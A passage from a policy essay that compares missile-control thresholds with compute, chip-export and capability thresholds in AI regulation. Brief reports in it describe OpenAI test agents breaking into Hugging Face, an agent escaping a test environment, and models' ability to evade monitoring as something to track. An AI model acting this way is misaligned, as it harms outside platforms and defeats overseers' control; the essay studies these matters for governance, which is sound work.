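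*Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (Sokolski, 1993) describes what followed. Henry Sokolski, then the Pentagon's official for non-proliferation policy, took part in the talks. De Klerk telephoned President Bush within two days to complain, and Bush, who had not known about the sanctions, was annoyed. A senior State Department official then offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa built only a civilian launcher and accepted inspections. Sokolski and others objected that engineers could reprogram a launcher as a missile within hours. They won the argument, and the Americans told South Africa in Cape Town that they would support its entry to the MTCR only if it gave up the launcher.

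At dinner Pik Botha, the foreign minister, asked what South Africa would get in return. One of the Americans offered him membership of the MTCR and of "the family of nations". Botha replied, "Yeah, fine. But what do we really get?" Sokolski told him that South Africa would recover up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 engineers, all then tied up in a rocket that could never pay for itself.

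A RAND study of launch costs supported this claim, and the South African government stopped subsidising the project. Its managers spent a year looking for European customers and found almost none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund warned that they would have difficulty approving new loans if the government kept funding the project. Botha announced the end of the programme on 30 June 1993. The SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (1995) gives the year as 1995, which must be a mistake, because Sokolski was already writing about the announcement in 1993.

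Sokolski calls the outcome a direct result of American efforts. He had commissioned the RAND study and made the case to Botha, so he had reason to emphasise the economic argument. Even so, by his own account, Botha cared little about joining the regime. The MTCR got the talks started because American law tied sanctions to its list of controlled goods. After that, the economic argument mainly persuaded the government, which had already given up nuclear weapons.

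### The other programmes that ended

| Country | What it gave up | What the two numbers did | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Two military missile programmes, early 1990s | Little | Embargo on parts; offer of American space technology |
| Taiwan | A satellite launcher that could have become a missile, 1990 | Little | American pressure; poor economics of satellite launches |
| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia | Category I missiles, 1990s and early 2000s | Defined which missiles had to go | Soviet collapse; desire to join Western institutions |
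| Libya | Agreed in 2003 to eliminate its Category I missiles | Defined which missiles had to go | Wider settlement over its illicit weapons |

Brazil gave up less than the others, keeping its launcher when it joined the MTCR in 1995. Membership also made it eligible to import the technology the embargo had denied it. South Africa had scrapped its launcher two years earlier to satisfy the United States. The same thresholds covered both rockets, so the different results came from a change in American policy.

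Eastern Europe offers the best evidence that the choice of range threshold mattered. The Scud-B only just falls in Category I, and a threshold of 500 km would probably have left it out. Because the founders chose 300 km, American diplomats could cite an agreed rule when they asked former Soviet allies to destroy their Scuds. They did not always succeed. In 1997 Ukraine was still refusing to give up its Scuds, and President Leonid Kuchma insisted on the right to build new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km.

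Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually all of these cases. He argues that the regime made missile non-proliferation an accepted goal, which diplomats could pursue when a new government or the end of a conflict gave them an opening. This argument is sensible and fits the Argentine and South African cases well. But he is wrong to count a Chinese decision in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan as a success, because the CIA later confirmed that Pakistan had them.

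### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

North Korea is the MTCR's clearest failure. It was already so isolated that there was little left for American sanctions to cut off, and missile sales earned it badly needed foreign currency. NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview* describes a programme that began with foreign help and became almost completely indigenous. Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, disputes how independent it ever was. He sees evidence of support from the Soviet Union and then from Russia, with Russian engineers apparently working in North Korea. If he is right, part of the failure lay in enforcement by Russia, which joined the MTCR in 1995.

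Iran bought Soviet Scuds second-hand from Libya and Syria during its war with Iraq, then turned to North Korea. Bowen reports that parts and plans for the SS-4, a Soviet missile with a range of 2,000 km, also reached Iran from Russia. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket's exhaust, were still arriving through North Korea in 2010. Karp thinks such imports show that Iran still depended on foreign technology. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin thinks Iran's own industry had grown too capable for export controls to stop it, though imports could still speed it up.

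China supplied Pakistan with the M-11, and in the mid-1990s North Korea supplied it with longer-range missiles and the means to make them. Pollack notes that by 1999 a Pakistani laboratory was marketing missiles based on the North Korean technology.

China disputed that the M-11 was in Category I, and accepted the American test of inherent capability only in 1994, when it had probably already delivered the missiles. The Nodong missiles that North Korea supplied to Iran and Pakistan were far over both thresholds, but North Korea had never accepted the rules. Russia had accepted them, yet missile technology still leaked from it to Iran. Governments had to use other tools, such as diplomacy. The United States held five rounds of missile talks with North Korea between 1996 and 2000, and Kim Jong Il committed to a moratorium on ballistic missile tests, according to the National Committee on North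 Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korean Missile Test Activity* (2023) counts only one North Korean missile launch from 1994 to 2002, then 43 between 2003 and 2009. Diplomacy may have contributed to the low number of launches before 2003, though North Korea was also desperately poor.

The UN Security Council later restricted missile trade with North Korea and Iran. It used the MTCR's annex to specify the goods, but in effect barred all of them and did not treat Category I differently. The regime's list was therefore useful even where its range and payload thresholds no longer affected which goods were barred.

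### The 1995 intelligence estimate

American intelligence agencies relied partly on the MTCR in a forecast that set off a political fight. National Intelligence Estimate 95-19, of November 1995, predicted that for the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous United States or Canada. One reason it gave was that countries with intercontinental missiles had joined the regime or agreed to follow it, and would not want to flout it by selling one. The estimate also called the MTCR a "substantial barrier" to countries trying to buy missile technology.

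Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defence, accused the Clinton administration of shaping the estimate to avoid building one. Congress's audit office concluded in August 1996 that the estimate had presented important assumptions as fact-based judgements. That December an outside panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, found no evidence of political interference, but thought the agencies had placed "too much of a burden" on a voluntary regime in which each country makes its own decisions.

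The forecast seems to have been right for the 15 years it covered. North Korea launched the Taepodong-1 in 1998 and the larger Taepodong-2 in 2006, but had not shown a working intercontinental missile by 2010. By 2018 Spector credited it with one that could reach at least the western United States.

This does not prove that the regime caused the 15-year delay, because North Korea's poverty and the difficulty of the engineering could have done so. If Schiller's evidence of Russian help is sound, the critics were also right about how weak the barrier was.

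### Comparisons across countries

Case histories are easy to pick selectively, so wider comparisons are useful. In *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Barkley (2008) studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that a country became more likely to acquire ballistic missiles as more of its neighbours had them. He also found that norms arising from the MTCR reduced that likelihood, but not by enough to offset the effect of a neighbour's arsenal. The regime existed for only the last ten years of his data, and the Cold War ended during those years, so it is hard to be confident that the regime caused the reduction.

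*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), an undergraduate research paper from the University of Pennsylvania, lists every ballistic missile that countries held in May 2017. It concludes that the regime slowed the spread of these missiles and kept new missile powers to fairly basic designs. Such a list can show that the spread slowed, but other evidence is needed to show that the regime was the cause.

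Karp makes a similar comparison for the longest ranges. Roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but by 2012 he counted only four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. He attributes the decline more to the norm against missiles than to technical obstacles, because several of the countries that stopped went on developing space rockets. Mistry, however, argues in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may weaken a government's determination for a time but cannot ultimately stop it from building missiles. The two views are compatible, since a delay can last longer than the government that wanted the missile, as it did in South Africa.

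No public count for 2025 or 2026 seems to be as careful as Spector's 2018 list, which names 15 definite holders of powerful missiles. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and Poland have since received, ordered or gained approval to buy American cruise missiles that probably belong in Category I. Adding them brings the total to about 20. Turkey may belong on the list too, and Syria's position has been unclear since the Assad government fell in December 2024. Including large drones would make the list much longer.

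The four additions are allies without weapons of mass destruction, so by Spector's reasoning they do not add to the nuclear danger. A count of countries also misses changes in the missiles. The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) describes missiles that are more accurate and harder to intercept, and a growing role for armed groups as well as states.

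### Eroded, or never decisive

If the thresholds were once decisive and then eroded, we would expect to find that governments refused sales in the 1990s that they would approve now. If the thresholds were never decisive, most buyers who failed to get a missile would have failed anyway, for lack of money, skill or interest. The best evidence would be member governments' records of requests for Category I items, including requests that buyers dropped after an informal warning, but these records are confidential. Argentine and South African archives could also help if they show whether shortages of parts had stalled the rocket programs before the money ran out.

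The cluster of export missiles with ranges of 280 and 290 km, just under the 300 km limit, shows that the thresholds changed the behaviour of missile exporters. It is much weaker evidence about a country like North Korea, which was building its own missiles and ignored the limit.

The Tomahawk is the most suggestive evidence of erosion. After decades of supplying it only to Britain, the United States approved three new foreign buyers within about two years. The missile's range had always been far above the threshold, so a change in range can't explain the new approvals. Washington may have become more willing to sell, or the allies, facing a stronger China and a war in Europe, may have started asking. A record of earlier requests that Washington turned down would settle whether its willingness had changed.

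## Numerical thresholds in AI law, chip exports and company policy

Most AI thresholds in law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model or the speed of a chip, both of which a company knows before anyone uses its product. Newer thresholds, mostly in company policies, are based on what a finished model can do or how quickly models are improving.

### Training compute in European law

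To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would finish in just under four weeks.

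The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two training-compute thresholds. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out both thresholds.

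The 10^25 figure covers all the computation used to train a model. This includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, as well as later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), let a provider rebut that presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users.

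The European Commission may change the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds as technology develops. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold" and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it.

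The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall as technology improves. The Commission's guidance describes the threshold as "currently under review".

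Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU had amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with practical problems such as late technical standards (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*, a regularly updated timeline).

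### American laws and bills

The United States set a compute threshold first, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could revise these figures. It never completed a permanent reporting rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

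In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires disclosure.

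California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It calls a model "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better attempts at a task) by the developer. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027 the state's technology department will recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

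New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with spending on computation. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

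| Threshold | What counts | Main consequence | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; safety duties | European Commission, subject to objection |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Public reports, incident reports, safety plans | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety plans, incident reports | State legislature |
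| US order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Department |

Regulators usually cannot see how much computation a model took, because laboratories keep the figure secret. On 4 December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish argued that a threshold at that level misses capable models when used on its own, and that this was why the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 went unregulated. OpenAI agents undergoing a test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

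IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of these remarks, adds that Anthropic had supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point and had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though the efficiency claim also promotes Anthropic's engineering.

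The disclosure does not put Anthropic outside California's law. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that McCandlish's figure includes the training after pretraining, which SB 53 also counts. But McCandlish said "most" models, and a reply to the post suggests the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have needed more. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer under the law, though its smaller models do not trigger the release reports.

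*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already questioned these laws' assumption that AI would become more capable mainly through larger pretraining runs. Companies were starting to get better results by having models reason for longer before answering, and none of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it answers.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

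The third proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials could enforce such a limit only after choosing a way to measure capability. The powers in these bills rest on evaluation and official judgement, but it is less clear whether the bills also use a compute figure to define which models they cover.

### Chips made for export limits

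The United States limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, for fear that the Chinese armed forces would benefit. The first limits, in October 2022, combined two measurements. One was processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An exporter needed a licence for a chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The score was the number of operations the chip could do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips. The Commerce Department's policy was to refuse such licences for China by default.

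Because a chip had to cross both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing one specification. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. It also cut the link speed of the faster H100 and sold that version as the H800. Neither chip lost any processing performance.

In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the definition, after officials concluded that chips below the old limit were still very useful for training large models. The department kept the processing formula, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the limit, into an equally powerful system. The strictest controls now applied to any data-centre chip with a score of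 at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier required exporters to notify the department before selling some weaker chips.

Nvidia then made the H20. Its processing score was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one part of the lower tier began, and its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other part began. The H20 had about 85 per cent less arithmetic speed than the H100, but Nvidia restored the H100's full link speed and increased the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. Neither link speed nor memory bandwidth counted towards the limits.

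| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Over the 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Under the 2022 limits, over those of 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 3,350 | Over the 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 | Under the 2022 limits, over those of 2023 |
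| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 4,000 | Under the 2023 limits |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 4,800 | Over the 2023 limits; case-by-case review from 2026 |

The H20 was much worse than an H100 for training large models but far more competitive for running them, because a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic. Models that reason at length before answering made the H20's strength at running them more valuable.

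Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that she would quickly control any chip redesigned around a threshold. But the H20 stayed on sale to China until April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export it there. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which in effect made one product's specifications a new limit.

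The administration reversed course within months. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for a 25 per cent share. The H200's processing score is more than three times the 2023 limit.

The Commerce Department put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Exports to China can now receive case-by-case review if a chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments relative to American sales. The rule added memory bandwidth to the published test more than two years after Nvidia had designed a chip to take advantage of its omission. But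 it also set the processing limit at over four times the old one, so its main effect was to make stronger chips eligible for sale.

The Biden administration had also tried to combine the chip and model thresholds. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most countries and required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

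The US government had earlier limited computer exports by processing power. In 1996 an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer to military users in countries such as China, India and Russia if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial processors soon approached that speed, and successive administrations raised the limit to 6,500, 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally, in 2002, 190,000, a 95-fold increase in six years. Congress's audit office concluded around the end of 2000 that the metric was outdated, partly because buyers could link many small computers into a powerful one. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which gives different weights to different types of processor.

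### Company thresholds for faster research

Several AI companies have adopted thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry that such a system could help build a better one, which would improve its successor even faster, until safety work could not keep up.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. One sign of Critical is that the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes a comparable level without a number, as AI progress that has substantially accelerated from historical rates.

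Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the most explicit calculation. It measured growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training method. The company estimated that the effective compute behind the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35, rounded to 1,000-fold. Either observed or projected growth could count.

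In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic can revise its own policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so meeting the threshold does not seem to oblige it to stop developing more capable models.

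Outsiders have only part of the evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the increase to help from AI, though researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

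METR's estimate is close to the policy's two years' progress in one, but it compares performance on tasks with a recent period, whereas the 2025 policy compared effective compute with 2018 to 2024. METR's doubling therefore makes Anthropic's expectation more plausible but cannot confirm that the company has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed reporting three more things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents inside the company, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures.

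### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a single measurement that every laboratory could use. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that did:

log-perplexity = − average of ln (probability given to the correct token)

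A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also use the term "pretraining loss" for a model's log-perplexity right after pretraining.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If so, better prediction should warn of new abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

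Pachocki also expected models at those levels to be harder to monitor. The post calls for common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" (quoted at length in David Manheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

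Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on some of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If such a change came from better methods, compute thresholds could miss much of it. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

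On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the idea part of a broader proposal. They wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted shared rules so that a laboratory would not fall behind for being careful. They said OpenAI had itself lost ground in this way in September, when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment.

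Altman and Brockman tied the first threshold to whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not give a number for it, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Comparing laboratories would also be difficult, because a model's score depends on its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 900 units. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model falls within Pachocki's window without being any better. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a limit.

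Laboratories could correct for this by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. They would still need a common test text that none of their models had trained on, whereas OpenAI used its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores even if at first they allow comparisons only among one company's models. Such scores would show the direction of progress but could not support a common limit.

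Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Past scores therefore give little guidance on where to set a limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own scores over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's data and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

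The main one is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
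| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The capability index is Anthropic's, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the models were tested in different configurations. A gap of a few points may therefore mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss, especially since OpenAI trained o3 to reason before answering, a kind of improvement that pretraining loss would not show.

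Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat a limit on low scores by making their models look worse at prediction than they are. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, explains that a developer could change its training to worsen the reported loss with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Laboratories lack access to one another's models, so they could not easily detect this.

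The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier than pretraining, because rewarding the wrong behaviour can teach a model goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

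These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. If the "other measurements" included tests of finished models, o3 could have reached the limit through those tests even though its loss did not. But Altman and Brockman made perplexity central to their plan, and neither they nor Pachocki said what the other measurements should be or how much they should count.

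Kaplan's alternative would track a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan would combine this with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improvement.

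## What missile thresholds can and cannot teach about AI thresholds

Writers on AI policy often look to arms control for precedents, but they tend to mention the MTCR only in passing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a literature that draws mostly on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties and on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the MTCR in a footnote among the precedents for an agreement on AI chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts the MTCR with controls on AI, arguing that export controls can limit the missiles that would carry a nuclear weapon but that digital models are much harder to contain. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) come closest to the MTCR's method in suggesting that states could limit the size, weight or payload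 of weapons that use AI, because inspectors can see these from outside.

None of these works seems to examine how the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds held up. So the lessons below are inferences from the missile record, except where credited to an author. Each lesson also depends on an assumption about AI, and some of those assumptions are shaky.

### Agree on how to count

The MTCR's members had no agreed way to calculate range when they argued over the Black Shaheen, and the sale went ahead. The same could happen with training compute if two reasonable ways of counting it put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

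Training compute is already counted in more than one way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, notes that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning, whereas the EU counts everything meant to improve a model before release. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count pretraining alone. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Excluding one small robotics model, the largest increase they knew of was about 14 per cent, which would bring a model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP to just over 10^26.

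Heim and Koessler think it matters whether a compute threshold counts fine-tuning. They would leave it out because it adds little computation, because the known link between compute and performance is based on pretraining, and because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time. The first reason was a good one in 2024, but developers have since put much more effort into post-training, the training that follows pretraining. According to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If post-training made up half of a model's total compute, including it would double the count.

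Governments should therefore settle the counting rules before a valuable model's status depends on them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a different approach in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may preview. A secret threshold is harder to design around, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

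### Count what an owner could unlock

China advertised the M-11 with an 800 kg warhead, and American officials asked how far it would fly with 500 kg. A similar question makes sense for an AI model if its owner can cheaply get better performance from it than the released version shows.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They want evaluators to apply such improvements before measuring what a model can do, much as the energy test assumes a lighter warhead.

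In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and calls a model catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe, or even to help develop another system that would. This definition sets no limit on the modifications, so it could cover almost any large model. Warren Christopher's description of inherent capability had the same weakness.

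The energy test avoided this problem by holding a missile's motor and propellant fixed. A test for AI could hold the pretrained model fixed and give evaluators a set budget for improving it, such as 1 per cent of the original training compute. Different evaluators could then repeat the test. But a rocket's maximum range can be calculated from its energy, whereas an AI evaluation doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. If one team uses the whole budget without finding a dangerous ability, a more skilful team might still find one.

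### Expect designs just under the line

Missile makers offered ranges of 280 and 290 km because crossing 300 km with a heavy enough payload could lose them the sale. AI developers will behave similarly if crossing a threshold is expensive and they can stay under it while still giving customers what they want. Nvidia's chips for China met both conditions.

Training compute meets these conditions less clearly. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using the same methods cannot reduce compute without getting a weaker model, but might be able to hold down its score on a particular benchmark. In California, a developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP must produce reports and safety plans, but it can still sell the model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run that size would cost about $70 million at optimistic prices. A company willing to spend that much probably would not shrink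 the run to avoid these requirements.

A prohibition would give developers a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Under such an agreement, we should expect many runs of around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the resulting models would become more capable as training methods improved.

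Outsiders would also struggle to see such a cluster. Missile makers print ranges in their brochures, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial AI developers do not disclose their training compute. Regulators therefore need figures for models somewhat below a threshold as well as above it. The proposed agreement's monitored band would supply them, roughly as Category II lets MTCR members review missiles that fall short of Category I.

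### What can replace training compute

The MTCR's founders paired range with payload because a missile's owner can trade one for the other. A threshold on training compute alone limits only one of several factors that make a model capable. If developers can use the other factors to make up for less compute, regulators should limit combinations of factors.

Better methods are the most general substitute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to account for them:

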